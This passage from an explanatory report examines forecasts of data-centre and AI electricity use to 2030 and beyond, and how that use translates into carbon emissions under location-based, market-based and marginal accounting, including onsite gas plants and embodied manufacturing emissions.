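The IEA's 2025 forecast for the United States, about 430 TWh, is well below Smith and colleagues' main case and near the bottom of EPRI's range of roughly 390 to 800 TWh. Smith and colleagues use much the same method as the IEA, and they take the gap between the two forecasts as a sign of how sensitive such forecasts are to assumptions about chip shipments. If Smith and colleagues are right about the United States and the IEA is right about everywhere else, data centres would use about 1,170 TWh worldwide in 2030.

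### A small share of the total and a larger share of the growth

The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* expects world electricity consumption to rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030. With the April 2026 forecast for data centres, two different shares follow:

share of growth = (950 − 485) ÷ (33,600 − 28,200) = 465 ÷ 5,400 ≈ 9 per cent

share of the 2030 total = 950 ÷ 33,600 ≈ 3 per cent

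Data centres' share of the growth in electricity demand helps show how much new supply they will require, and their share of total demand shows how large they are beside other uses. With the November forecast of 1,000 TWh, they account for 9.5 per cent of the growth and 3 per cent of the total. With the higher US estimate, and the extra demand added to the world total as well, the shares are about 12 and 3.5 per cent.

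These are shares for all data centres. AI-focused sites account for about 310 of the 465 TWh of growth, or a little under 6 per cent of the world's increase. (By coincidence, 465 TWh is also what the IEA expects those sites to use in 2030, and it is easy to mistake one figure for the other.)

Estimates of world electricity use are uncertain by about as much as data centres consume. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts world use in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, 400 TWh more than the agency's earlier figure. The difference hardly changes the percentages, but it shows how small data centres' share of world use still is.

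Other sources of growth are much larger. The IEA expects China alone to add about 2,600 TWh by 2030, and transport, mainly electric vehicles, to contribute more than a tenth of the world's increase. In 2025, too, data centres added only 70 TWh of the roughly 800 TWh increase in total electricity demand, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

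In the United States, however, data centres accounted for about half of all growth in electricity demand in 2025. The IEA expects the same share to 2030, when the country should be using at least 420 TWh more than in 2025. The US share is higher than the global one because about 85 per cent of data-centre consumption is in the United States, Europe and China, while emerging economies account for roughly 80 per cent of world demand growth. Data centres are therefore a main cause of rising electricity demand in the United States, but not in the world as a whole.

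Even in the US, data centres' share of growth in electricity demand depends on how much other demand is expected to grow. Smith and colleagues expect data centres to add 457 TWh between 2024 and 2030, roughly twice the increase implied by the IEA's forecast, yet they put the share of US growth at only a third. This is because they expect other users to add 926 TWh, based on forecasts from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability. The IEA expects other users to add about 210 TWh. A higher forecast for data centres can therefore come with a lower share of growth, so the share means little unless total growth is also given.

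### How earlier forecasts failed

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills warned in *Forbes* that the digital economy could use half of America's electricity within a decade. Mills had estimated that the internet already used about 8 per cent. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley found this estimate about eight times too high, mainly because he had assumed that each piece of equipment drew far more power than it did.

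The next warning, based on better data, came in 2007, when the US Environmental Protection Agency told Congress that the country's data centres had used about 61 TWh in 2006 and could use more than 100 TWh by 2011 if trends continued. The trends did not continue, and later estimates put consumption at about 60 TWh a year between 2014 and 2016.

Masanet and colleagues estimated in a 2020 *Science* paper that data-centre electricity use worldwide had also barely grown, reaching about 205 TWh in 2018, only slightly more than in 2010. Companies had consolidated the work of several servers onto one machine, manufacturers had cut the power that idle servers drew, and much computing had moved from company server rooms to hyperscale sites with much less energy overhead.

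Forecasters then underestimated growth. In 2016 the Lawrence Berkeley researchers expected US consumption to stay nearly flat until 2020. In December 2024 Berkeley Lab reported that consumption had tripled in ten years and could double or triple again by 2028. The 2016 forecast was based on careful data on servers, but AI had hardly begun to affect what companies bought.

Data centres cannot repeat some of the savings they made in the 2010s. A company that moves its work from a site with a PUE of 2 to one with a PUE of 1.15 cuts its total electricity use by more than 40 per cent, leaving only 0.15 units of overhead for each unit of computing. Smith and colleagues estimate that the average US PUE fell from 1.55 in 2018 to 1.45 in 2024 and will reach 1.36 in 2030. That would save 12 per cent over twelve years, far too little to offset the growth in servers.

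AI has also changed the mix of servers in use. In 2018 the United States had 16.3 million servers, nearly all of them conventional. By 2024 it had 30.9 million, of which 4.2 million had AI accelerators, and Smith and colleagues expect almost 19 million AI servers by 2030. An AI server with eight GPUs will soon average more than 4 kilowatts over the year, so the number of servers and the power each one uses have both risen.

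Efficiency could surprise forecasters again. In the IEA's High Efficiency Case, people use AI as much as in the central forecast, but developers choose smaller models, make them more efficient and run more of them on users' own devices. Past forecasts that projected a recent trend for five or ten years have been wrong in both directions, so their failure doesn't show that today's forecasts are too high. It is a reason to give more weight to forecasts for the next two years, when chip orders are already known, than to those for 2030.

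### Why the queue for grid connections overstates demand

Much of the present alarm comes from the number of data centres waiting for a grid connection. By December 2024, large customers in Texas had requested 63 gigawatts, about three-quarters of it for data centres. The total passed 130 gigawatts four months later and 230 gigawatts by January 2026, according to the IEA's April 2026 report. Texas's record demand is 85 gigawatts. In the United Kingdom, 140 proposed data centres could together require 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's peak demand, according to *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, an article from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology.

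If every project in the Texas queue connected and ran at full power all year, together they would use about 2,000 TWh, more than four times what all the world's data centres used in 2025. Most of these projects are applications, not funded plans. A developer who does not know which utility can connect a site first has good reason to apply to several, and each utility counts the request. Some applicants do not yet have a customer or financing.

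Developers who do build usually request more power than they will use, to leave room for backup, maintenance and later expansion. Suppose a developer asks three utilities for 1 gigawatt each, builds one site and draws half a gigawatt on average. The utilities' queues would include 3 gigawatts of requests, six times the developer's average use.

National figures are also confusing because some queues mix consumers with power stations. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of stalled projects worldwide, including wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres.

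Regulators are trying to remove speculative projects from the queue by demanding larger payments, tighter timetables and proof that a site is ready to build. These reforms could shrink the queue without any fall in real demand. Project lists still show where companies want to build. In the Middle East, proposed sites total almost 10 gigawatts, and some are so large compared with existing capacity that cancelling one could change a country's forecast.

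### What limits growth before 2030

Even companies with land, customers and money have to wait for equipment and grid connections. The IEA's April 2026 report puts typical delays at two to three years for transformers and around five years for gas turbines. A grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. On-site gas plants could avoid the wait for a grid connection, but only about a fifth of the planned US projects had begun clearing land or building when the agency checked satellite images.

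The tightest limit may be memory chips. AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which takes three times as much factory capacity to make as the same amount of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. A new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation, so the shortage could last until at least late 2027. Analysts think memory production can support at most 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year until then, which is roughly the pace in the IEA's central forecast. Orders beyond that would lengthen the waiting list without adding to electricity use.

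War in the Middle East has also put the supply of helium at risk. Chipmakers use helium to cool their equipment and have no good substitute for it. Qatar produced about a third of the world's supply before the fighting damaged its plants in 2026. Chipmakers have been relying on stocks and other suppliers since then.

Local opposition also slows construction. Lawsuits, moratoriums and protests blocked or delayed at least $156 billion of US projects in 2025, according to the monitoring group Data Center Watch (cited in S&P Global, 2026). A delayed project may open later or in another state, so the figure does not measure lost demand.

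These limits explain why the IEA left its 2030 forecast almost unchanged in April 2026 even as technology companies raised their spending by three-quarters. In its highest 2025 scenario, called Lift-Off, consumption tripled by 2030, to roughly 1,250 TWh. The agency now thinks such fast growth is less likely because shortages are keeping growth closer to its central forecast. Smith and colleagues, by contrast, did not model changes in supply chains or the availability of grid power beyond what the industry's shipment forecasts already reflect. Their higher US figure could prove too high if chips are delivered before there is enough electricity to run them.

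### How a loss of investment could cut demand

An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt including its computers, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power station. The IEA's forecast implies $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030. Leading technology companies used to pay for construction mostly from their own earnings, but their planned spending for 2026 would use nearly all the cash they generate. AI companies borrowed around $200 billion in 2025 and will have to borrow more.

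Lenders and shareholders therefore influence how much electricity AI uses. Investors had become more cautious by early 2026. Companies that specialise in renting out AI computing had lost almost all their stock-market gains since March 2025, even as spending on new sites kept rising. In China, senior officials including the president have warned against building too much, and companies have cancelled many projects. The IEA's Headwinds Case describes slower growth if AI earns less than investors hope or borrowing becomes more expensive.

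A sharp loss of funding could make consumption fall outright. If companies install 20 gigawatts of AI servers a year and each server lasts five years, 100 gigawatts are in place. If purchases then drop to 5 gigawatts, 20 retire over the next year and only 5 replace them, leaving 85. Total demand would fall by less, because owners would probably run some old chips for longer and conventional data centres would continue to grow. The example also assumes a steady fleet. During a boom, fewer old chips retire each year, so a fall would take longer to appear.

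### Why demand could rise faster after 2030

The shortages that slow growth now also give manufacturers a reason to expand. New memory factories, turbine plants and power lines should be operating by the early 2030s. If people are also using agents and other heavy forms of AI much more by then, companies will be able to build the data centres they cannot build today. The IEA therefore thinks data-centre electricity demand after 2030 could exceed its earlier high case. In that case, published in 2025, data centres use about 4.4 per cent of the world's electricity in 2035, according to PV Tech, about 45 per cent more than in the central case.

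Forecasts of data-centre demand in 2035 are changing too fast to support a precise figure. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reports that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, forecast US demand of 106 gigawatts in December 2025 and 194 gigawatts seven months later. The December forecast was already 36 per cent above the one from April 2025, so the forecast rose to about two and a half times its April level in 15 months.

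## Converting electricity into carbon emissions

Emissions equal electricity use multiplied by carbon intensity, so each gram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour adds 1,000 tonnes for every terawatt-hour (TWh). This calculation is easy, but choosing the right carbon intensity is harder. A company, a campaign group and an economist can agree on how much electricity a site uses and still report emissions that differ tenfold because they use different carbon intensities.

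### One site under three methods

A hypothetical data centre uses 1 TWh a year, and its owner has contracts for 0.9 TWh of wind power in the same region. The power plants on the regional grid emit 350 grams per kilowatt-hour on average. The residual mix, which is the electricity that nobody has bought as clean, emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. When demand rises, the grid operator calls on gas plants that emit 450 grams per kilowatt-hour.

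| Method | Calculation | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 1 TWh × 350 grams | 350,000 |
| Market-based | 0.1 TWh × 400 grams | 40,000 |
| Marginal | 1 TWh × 450 grams | 450,000 |

The location-based figure is the site's share of the local grid's emissions, in proportion to the electricity it uses. All users' shares add up to the grid's total, so the method is suitable for measuring an industry's footprint. The owner gets no credit under this method for buying wind power.

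The market-based figure is based on the electricity the company has paid for. A wind farm it contracts with feeds the same grid as other power plants, so the company's site physically runs on the same mix of electricity as its neighbours. The contracts reduce the company's reported emissions whether or not they led anyone to build a wind farm.

Marginal accounting estimates how much emissions change because the site exists, which is what a government needs to know before it approves one. It depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. The site adds 45,000 tonnes if its contracts paid for wind farms that nobody would have built without them and those farms replace output from the same gas plants, but 450,000 if the farms would have been built anyway. A site can also affect emissions before it opens. Vanderbauwhede (2026) argues in *Estimating the growth in emissions from AI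 data centres* that power companies are keeping fossil-fuel plants open because they expect demand from AI. Marginal figures should not be added up across users, because if everyone on this grid counted 450 grams, the sum would exceed what its power plants emit.

Two of the methods conflict in a dispute over European data centres. Investigate Europe, a group of journalists, estimated that the continent's data centres emit 17 million tonnes a year and that Google's site at Eemshaven in the Netherlands has one of the largest footprints. Google objected that the analysis did not count its clean-energy purchases, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Datacentres in Europe Could Add 116m Tonnes of Yearly Emissions* (2026). Both sides can be right, because the journalists were estimating emissions from the power plants that serve the site, while Google was describing the energy it had bought.

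### The Harvard study of the largest US sites

The most detailed location-based estimate for the United States comes from the Harvard-led study of hyperscale sites, published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026. Its senior author, the Harvard biostatistician Francesca Dominici, explains the method in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (2026). No public list of hyperscale sites existed, so the team compiled one with 403 entries and checked each against satellite images. They estimated how much electricity each site used between May 2024 and April 2025, trying a range of operating levels because they could not see how hard the computers were working. They then estimated each site's emissions from its regional mix of power plants, using data from the US Environmental Protection Agency.

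The central estimate of 82 TWh corresponds to 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, as Borenstein and McDermott (2026), in *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*, reported for the Associated Press. Across the operating levels, the range is 68 to 99 TWh and 21 to 31 million tonnes. Fossil fuels supplied about 54 per cent of the electricity, including 38 per cent from gas and 15 per cent from coal. The carbon intensity follows from the central figures:

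25.7 million tonnes ÷ 82 TWh ≈ 313 grams per kilowatt-hour

Both ends of the range give almost the same carbon intensity, so almost all the uncertainty is about how much electricity the sites use rather than how it was generated. Coal plants emit roughly 1,000 grams per kilowatt-hour and gas plants about 430, so the fuel mix of 15 per cent coal and 38 per cent gas also gives about 313 grams per kilowatt-hour.

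Emissions per kilowatt-hour vary widely by location. Virginia has 142 of the sites and about a quarter of the electricity use. Oregon uses the second most electricity, with 11 TWh compared with Ohio's 9 and Iowa's 7, but Virginia, Iowa and Ohio together produce about half the emissions, according to Focal News' *Harvard-led study finds largest U.S. data centers emit as much carbon* (2026). A kilowatt-hour in Wyoming, where coal is the main fuel, caused more than twice the emissions of one in Oregon, which has a lot of hydropower.

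### Why the Harvard group's two estimates disagree

An earlier preprint from the same research group, *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,132 US data centres of all sizes. It estimated their electricity use at 193 TWh and their emissions at 105.6 million tonnes, four times the 2026 emissions estimate. More than half of that gap comes from including smaller sites, which raises electricity use by a factor of 2.35. The rest comes from the preprint's higher carbon intensity of 548 grams per kilowatt-hour.

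Guidi and colleagues concluded that data centres' electricity was 48 per cent more carbon-intensive than the US average of 369 grams, but the 2026 study's figure for hyperscale sites was 313 grams, 15 per cent below that average. Only about a quarter of the sites' demand was in regions with dirtier power than the country as a whole. The sites used 1.8 per cent of US electricity and caused about 1.7 per cent of the power industry's emissions, based on the industry total of 1,485 million tonnes in Fortune (2026). Their electricity therefore seems to be about as clean as the US average or slightly cleaner.

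The preprint's carbon intensity is hard to reconcile with its fuel mix. Guidi and colleagues found that 56 per cent of the electricity came from fossil fuels, including 16 per cent from coal, which at the same typical rates gives about 330 grams per kilowatt-hour. Smaller sites on dirtier grids cannot plausibly explain the difference. If hyperscale sites average 313 grams, all the others would have to average about 720, which is more than the preprint's figure for the coal-heavy grid that serves Iowa. Oregon's main grid operator also has the highest intensity in the preprint of any serving the ten leading states. The preprint's electricity total is close to the 192 TWh that Smith and colleagues found for 2024 by a different method. At 330 grams per kilowatt-hour, that would produce about 64 million tonnes of emissions, so the preprint's 105.6 million is probably too high.

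Dominici told the Associated Press that the new estimate is two to three times what previous studies had shown. Her article compares it with one peer-reviewed estimate of 10.5 million tonnes, based on 2018 data. The study's range of 21 to 31 million tonnes fits that ratio, but the two estimates are for years more than half a decade apart. Much of the increase could be real growth, so it doesn't show that earlier researchers undercounted. Guidi and colleagues cited 31.5 million tonnes for all US data centres in 2018, which is more than the new figure for the largest sites alone. The new estimate is also lower than the one in the group's own preprint.

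In the press, Dominici compared the emissions to those of Denmark or Michigan. Denmark is a fair match, but the Michigan comparison is also misleading because her own article uses Michigan only as a comparison for electricity use, at the study's upper estimate.

The carbon intensity of electricity varies by region, so a figure for one region can't be applied to another. Investigate Europe's figure of 17 million tonnes corresponds to an estimated 77 TWh, or about 220 grams per kilowatt-hour. The IEA puts emissions from all the world's data-centre electricity at around 180 million tonnes in 2024, or roughly 430 grams per kilowatt-hour. The world average is higher than the US and European figures largely because China, which has many of the world's data centres, still generates most of its electricity from coal.

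### Gas plants beside the data centre

A location-based estimate assumes that a site takes power from the grid, but a growing number of US developers plan to generate their own. By October 2026 they had announced more than 100 gas plants at data centres, totalling over 115 gigawatts, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants in US* (2026). Plants totalling 4.9 gigawatts were operating, and 15.8 gigawatts were under construction. Engineers call such plants "behind the meter" because their electricity doesn't pass through the utility's meter.

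AI companies build their own power plants mainly to avoid the wait for a grid connection, even though building a plant usually costs more than connecting. President Trump's "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" adds some encouragement by asking developers to build plants for their own projects. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), a campaign group, notes that the pledge is voluntary and that many companies had announced such plants before it existed.

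A data centre without a grid connection needs spare turbines to cover breakdowns, maintenance and sharp swings in load. The IEA calculates that developers have to build 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than such a site demands. Planned capacity therefore overstates consumption, and 115 gigawatts of gas plants could reliably serve only about 68 to 88 gigawatts of demand. The need for spares also weakens the argument that onsite gas is quicker to build, because turbines are scarce. The agency expects about 15 to 27 gigawatts of onsite gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

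Estimates of these plants' emissions are much larger when they cover every plant announced. A Bloomberg analysis published by Fortune found that 99 proposed plants would emit about 318 million tonnes a year at normal operating rates, equal to a fifth of the US power industry's emissions. Newsroom America gives 345 million tonnes by 2035 for the whole 115 gigawatts, including other greenhouse gases. In *Greenhouse emissions expected to surge from gas-powered AI data centers*, written for the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Feldscher (2026) reports that the data centres and gas plants now being built could emit hundreds of millions of tonnes in the coming years. Most of the announced plants may never open, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

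The same numbers give a rough estimate for 2030. Dividing 345 million tonnes by 115 gigawatts gives 3 million tonnes per gigawatt, so 15 to 27 gigawatts would emit about 45 to 81 million tonnes a year. Much of this would replace emissions from the grid. If the turbines emit 500 grams per kilowatt-hour and the grid electricity they replace emits 313 grams, only 17 to 30 million tonnes would be extra. The increase would be smaller still if gas plants would have met the extra demand on the grid.

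The gap is likely to widen. Few of the planned plants will use combined-cycle turbines, which capture exhaust heat to generate more electricity from the same gas. Onsite plants also don't benefit as the grid gets cleaner, which *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes as a fossil burden that bypasses the grid. A grid at 350 grams whose intensity falls by 2.5 per cent a year, roughly the current world rate, reaches about 270 grams after ten years, while a turbine at 500 grams stays at 500. Some developers intend to use the plants only until a grid connection arrives, but Musfika Mishi of BloombergNEF has warned of "fossil fuel lock-in".

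The choice of fuel can affect an emissions forecast more than any other assumption. Carbon Brief's *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher* used the British government's figure of 11.2 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity in 2035 and varied the share of power from gas. With heavy use of gas, emissions would exceed 30 million tonnes, hundreds of times the government's estimate for the same data centres.

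### What a clean-power contract pays for

Under a power purchase agreement, a company promises to buy a wind or solar farm's output for years, often at a fixed price. The developer can then show a bank that the farm has a customer. The company also receives a certificate for each megawatt-hour generated, which it uses to lower its reported market-based emissions. Companies can also buy certificates without the electricity, including from wind farms and dams that have operated for decades. The usual market-based rules count certificates from both kinds of deal the same way, even though a long contract that a new solar farm needs to get a loan probably cuts emissions, while buying cheap certificates from an old dam probably changes very little.

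Companies have traditionally matched their purchases to their consumption over a whole year. If the invented 1 TWh site buys 1 TWh of solar power, its market-based emissions under yearly matching are zero. But the computers draw about 114 megawatts day and night, while the solar farm generates for perhaps ten hours in 24. Even if it meets all the site's demand in those hours, it supplies only 42 per cent of the site's electricity at the time of use. Under hourly matching, the other 58 per cent would be counted at the residual rate of 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, and the company would report about 233,000 tonnes.

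Supporters of hourly matching say it makes clean power claims believable and gives companies a reason to pay for batteries, nuclear plants and other sources that work after dark. Opponents say it costs more and may direct money to the wrong places. A company in a region with plenty of clean power might cut more emissions by paying for a solar farm on a coal-heavy grid elsewhere, but it would get no credit for this if it had to match its hourly use within its own region. Google and Microsoft have backed hourly matching, while Amazon and Meta have supported counting the emissions a project avoids. In October 2025 the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose standards most large companies follow, proposed requiring hourly matching for market-based claims.

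Google, Amazon and Meta have each reported buying enough clean power over a year to match all the electricity they used. Google also publishes an hourly share of carbon-free energy, which has been well below 100 per cent. Together with Microsoft, these companies used 110 TWh in 2024. Under location-based accounting, that electricity would account for about 34 million tonnes of emissions at the Harvard study's rate of 313 grams per kilowatt-hour, or about 48 million at the world data-centre average. With full yearly matching, the companies could report almost none of these emissions.

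The companies' total reported emissions have risen despite their contracts, partly because the totals include other sources, such as suppliers and construction. Guidi and colleagues note that Google's emissions rose 13 per cent in 2023 and that Microsoft's were 29 per cent above their 2020 level. Borenstein and McDermott cite a claim by the campaign group Climate Action Against Disinformation that the biggest technology companies' electricity use rose 240 per cent between 2022 and 2025. That implies growth of about 50 per cent a year, which is hard to reconcile with the 20 per cent that the IEA found for the four companies in 2024.

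A company that owns its gas turbines cannot use clean-power contracts to remove their emissions from its accounts. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol treats these as direct emissions, like those from a company's own lorries, and certificates apply only to purchased electricity. Moving to onsite gas could therefore raise reported emissions more than actual emissions, because a site that used to report almost nothing would have to report everything its turbines emit.

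### Emissions from making the equipment

The operating figures leave out embodied emissions, which come from making chips, servers and buildings. *Estimating the growth in emissions from AI data centres* adds them to the emissions from electricity. In a shorter version, *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change*, Vanderbauwhede explains that the model covers constructing the building and its cooling system, manufacturing the servers, and generating the electricity to run them. Chip production causes by far the most emissions in server manufacturing. The model somewhat understates the total because it leaves out supporting infrastructure such as roads, power lines and water supplies.

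*Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* (2025) calculates each chip's emissions from its area of silicon and the electricity, materials and process gases that a factory uses. Some of those gases warm the climate far more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The paper then adds emissions from the power supply, circuit board, casing and assembly, plus 6 per cent of the servers' embodied emissions for network equipment. Building a 1-megawatt data centre causes 1,829 tonnes of emissions, and repairs and replacements raise the total to 2,400 tonnes over 20 years.

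On those figures, the building for the hypothetical 1 TWh site, excluding its servers, would account for about 14,000 tonnes a year, or 27,000 if its capacity were twice its average draw. That is less than a tenth of the site's location-based emissions of 350,000 tonnes, but a third to two-thirds of its market-based emissions of 40,000 tonnes. Manufacturing therefore matters most for companies that run on clean power.

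Server life has a strong effect on the yearly figure:

yearly embodied emissions = emissions from manufacturing ÷ years of use

Vanderbauwhede assumes that AI servers last three years and considers that cautious, because owners replace them after one and a half to two. Smith and colleagues assumed five years for AI chips in their main case. Shortening a server's life from five years to three raises its yearly embodied emissions by two-thirds. Earlier versions of the model held the emissions from making a server constant, but the 2026 version lets them change as chips change.

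Vanderbauwhede finds that embodied emissions from manufacturing are considerable and, in the worst growth scenario, of the same order as those from electricity. The scenarios come from the IEA and McKinsey. However, the IEA's scenarios cover all data centres, and Vanderbauwhede treats their whole load as AI servers. Those curves start at about 250 TWh in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The totals for the IEA scenarios therefore overstate AI's contribution, although the evidence that manufacturing matters does not depend on those totals.

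The insurer Allianz reaches a similar conclusion about the embodied share in *Code, carbon, kilowatts*. Purchased electricity now causes more than 70 per cent of AI's footprint, leaving less than 30 per cent for everything else. If power generation becomes much cleaner by 2030, Allianz expects the embodied share to approach half, mostly because emissions from electricity would fall. A rising embodied share can therefore be a sign of progress.

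Published totals vary partly because some researchers include embodied emissions and others don't. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) lists emissions estimates for the world's data centres around 2020 that range from 38 to 330 million tonnes, depending on what they cover and whether they include manufacturing. From this range, it uses 220 million tonnes as the starting figure for AI alone. That is more than the IEA's estimate of emissions from the electricity used by all data centres in 2024, and embodied emissions can explain only part of the difference.

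### What companies do not disclose

Operators of large US sites rarely publish where the sites are or how much power each one draws, let alone how heavily they use their servers or how much of the work is AI. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (2025) found that disclosures often contain too little detail to establish even the total for a company's data centres. It estimates AI's 2025 emissions at 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Multiplying the 155 TWh that AI-focused sites used that year by the average carbon intensity of data-centre electricity worldwide gives about 67 million tonnes, towards the top of that range.

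Embodied emissions are even harder to check because manufacturers have published figures for only a few server models, and researchers have to estimate the rest from chip sizes and factory data. Google has done more than most companies to measure them, and *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) covers its equipment from raw materials through manufacturing and transport to disposal.

Companies that use AI without owning data centres know even less. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) notes that there is no widely accepted method for calculating their share of emissions, even though regulators and auditors are asking for one. A bank that pays for an AI assistant usually cannot find out which data centre processed its queries, so it has to guess whether the electricity came from a dam in Oregon or a coal plant in Wyoming.

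## Judging whether the emissions matter for the climate

If the IEA is right, data centres will cause about 1 per cent of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions in the early 2030s, and AI will cause only part of that. That would make AI a small contributor to climate change. Its emissions may still be a concern because they are growing while many others fall, and because companies are building gas plants to power it that could run for decades.

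### Projections for 2030 and 2035

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* forecasts that data-centre emissions will rise 70 per cent by 2030 while electricity use roughly doubles, as Kitson reported. Emissions grow more slowly than electricity because the power gets cleaner:

carbon intensity in 2030 = 1.7 ÷ 2 = 0.85 of the present level

That is a fall of 15 per cent, or nearly 18 per cent using the agency's figures of 485 TWh for 2025 and about 1,000 TWh for 2030. Over five years, it averages between 3 and 4 per cent a year, somewhat faster than the 2.5 per cent for world electricity as a whole.

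The IEA expects that by 2030 gas will supply around 60 per cent of the electricity for US data centres, coal will supply nearly half in China, and renewables will supply about 70 per cent in the European Union. At typical emission rates, coal alone would put a Chinese site at nearly 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, while a European site that used gas for the other 30 per cent would emit about 130. The US sites in the Harvard study, which ran on 38 per cent gas and 15 per cent coal, averaged 313 grams, whereas 60 per cent gas with no coal would come to about 258. More gas therefore cuts emissions if it replaces coal, but raises them if it replaces wind or nuclear power. Data centres are the largest buyers of renewable electricity, according to Kommersant's *МЭА* (2026), but their demand for fossil fuels is also growing.

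The estimate of emissions in 2030 depends on the starting year. A 70 per cent rise from the 180 million tonnes emitted in 2024 gives 306 million. Emissions in 2025 were probably nearer 205 million, because electricity use had grown 17 per cent, and a 70 per cent rise from that level gives about 350 million.

In April 2026 the IEA expected data centres to reach that level, around 350 million tonnes, only in 2035. This would be about 2 per cent of the electricity sector's emissions, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. So either emissions level off after 2030 or the November forecast is higher than the April one. IEA analysts wrote in RiEnergia, an Italian energy magazine, that with rapid AI adoption data centres' emissions could reach 500 million tonnes in 2035. They still concluded that fears of AI supercharging climate change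 "appear overstated". The agency first said this in April 2025, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025).

### Share of world emissions

Burning fuel released about 35 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024. The IEA estimates that electricity for data centres caused 0.5 per cent of that, equal to just under two days of the world's emissions from fuel.

AI's own share is smaller and less certain. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* estimates that AI-oriented sites emitted 20.4 million tonnes in 2024 and will emit 68.7 million in 2030. Its inventory relies on public evidence about individual sites, and its electricity totals are a little over half the IEA's in both years. If AI-focused sites use the 465 TWh that the IEA expects in 2030, at the average carbon intensity the Outlook implies for data centres, they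 will emit 140 to 160 million tonnes. Across these two estimates for 2030, AI would cause between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent of the world's fossil emissions.

Aviation causes about 2.5 per cent of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, five times as much as data centres did in 2024. Rottenberg and colleagues cite a review that estimated that all information and communication technology causes 2.1 to 3.9 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions, in the same range as aviation. That figure covers phones, laptops and networks as well as data centres, so using it to compare AI with flying overstates AI's share many times over.

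*BRIEFING* (Joshi, 2026), a campaigning analyst's review of the AI industry, finds that AI may already emit more over its life cycle than all international aviation. If international flights cause 60 per cent of aviation's emissions, they emit about 525 million tonnes. Data-centre electricity caused around 205 million tonnes in 2025. If making the chips and buildings accounts for 30 per cent of the total, then all data centres, including those that stream films, emitted about 290 million tonnes. Joshi's claim therefore requires much higher estimates of either electricity use or manufacturing emissions than most researchers give.

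Cement production causes roughly 7 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, about fourteen times as much as data centres. Air conditioning is closer to data centres in how much electricity demand it is expected to add. Gabbatiss reported that in 2025 the IEA expected air conditioning to add 651 TWh by 2030, compared with 530 for data centres, 838 for electric vehicles and 1,936 for industry. Electric vehicles replace petrol, so their extra demand usually cuts emissions overall, but air conditioners and data centres bring no such automatic saving. Cooling will also drive 40 per cent of the next decade's growth in useful energy (the heat, cold, light or motion people get after losses), according to *IEA*, Evans's (2026) Carbon Brief review of the Outlook.

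### Growth while other sectors decline

Data centres' electricity use grew by 17 per cent in 2025, while the world's grew by 3 per cent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Most other sectors should emit less by 2030, but the Outlook forecasts that data centres will add roughly 25 million tonnes of emissions a year until then.

That increase can look large or small depending on the comparison. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the world's total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation, grew by an average of 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade. This is about 130 million tonnes a year, and data centres' yearly increase is a fifth of that. But the world figure is a net change, left after much larger rises and falls offset each other, and the closer it is to zero, the larger any growing sector's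 share of it appears. Comparing data centres with another gross increase is more useful. The same analysis projects that India's fossil emissions will rise 4.4 per cent in 2026. India emits about 3 billion tonnes a year, so it would add about as much in one year as the world's data centres will add by 2030.

These figures also leave out that when energy demand grows faster, fewer new wind and solar farms replace coal because more are needed to meet the added demand. The Global Carbon Project, which compiles the yearly accounts of world emissions, found that solar, wind and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause.

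Location determines how far cleaner grids can offset the growth in AI's electricity use. *AI climate trajectories* projects that Oregon's AI sites will use nearly twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024 but emit half as much, because the grid's carbon intensity falls by about three-quarters. In the Netherlands, demand rises 67 per cent and emissions 19 per cent, while in Malaysia demand rises 8.1-fold and emissions 6.4-fold. Emissions from AI sites are projected to fall in only six of the 80 countries and US states the paper covers, and those six have less than 3 per cent of the projected capacity.

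### How long the new power plants will run

A data centre's owner can replace its chips in a few years, but a gas plant can run for thirty. The 15 to 27 gigawatts of onsite gas that the IEA expects to power data centres by 2030 would emit about 45 to 81 million tonnes a year, or 1.4 to 2.4 billion tonnes over thirty years. If the same turbines ran for five years and then served only as backup, the total would be about a sixth of that, or 0.2 to 0.4 billion tonnes. Nobody yet knows how long they will run, because that depends on when the sites get grid connections and whether their owners then stop using turbines they have already paid for.

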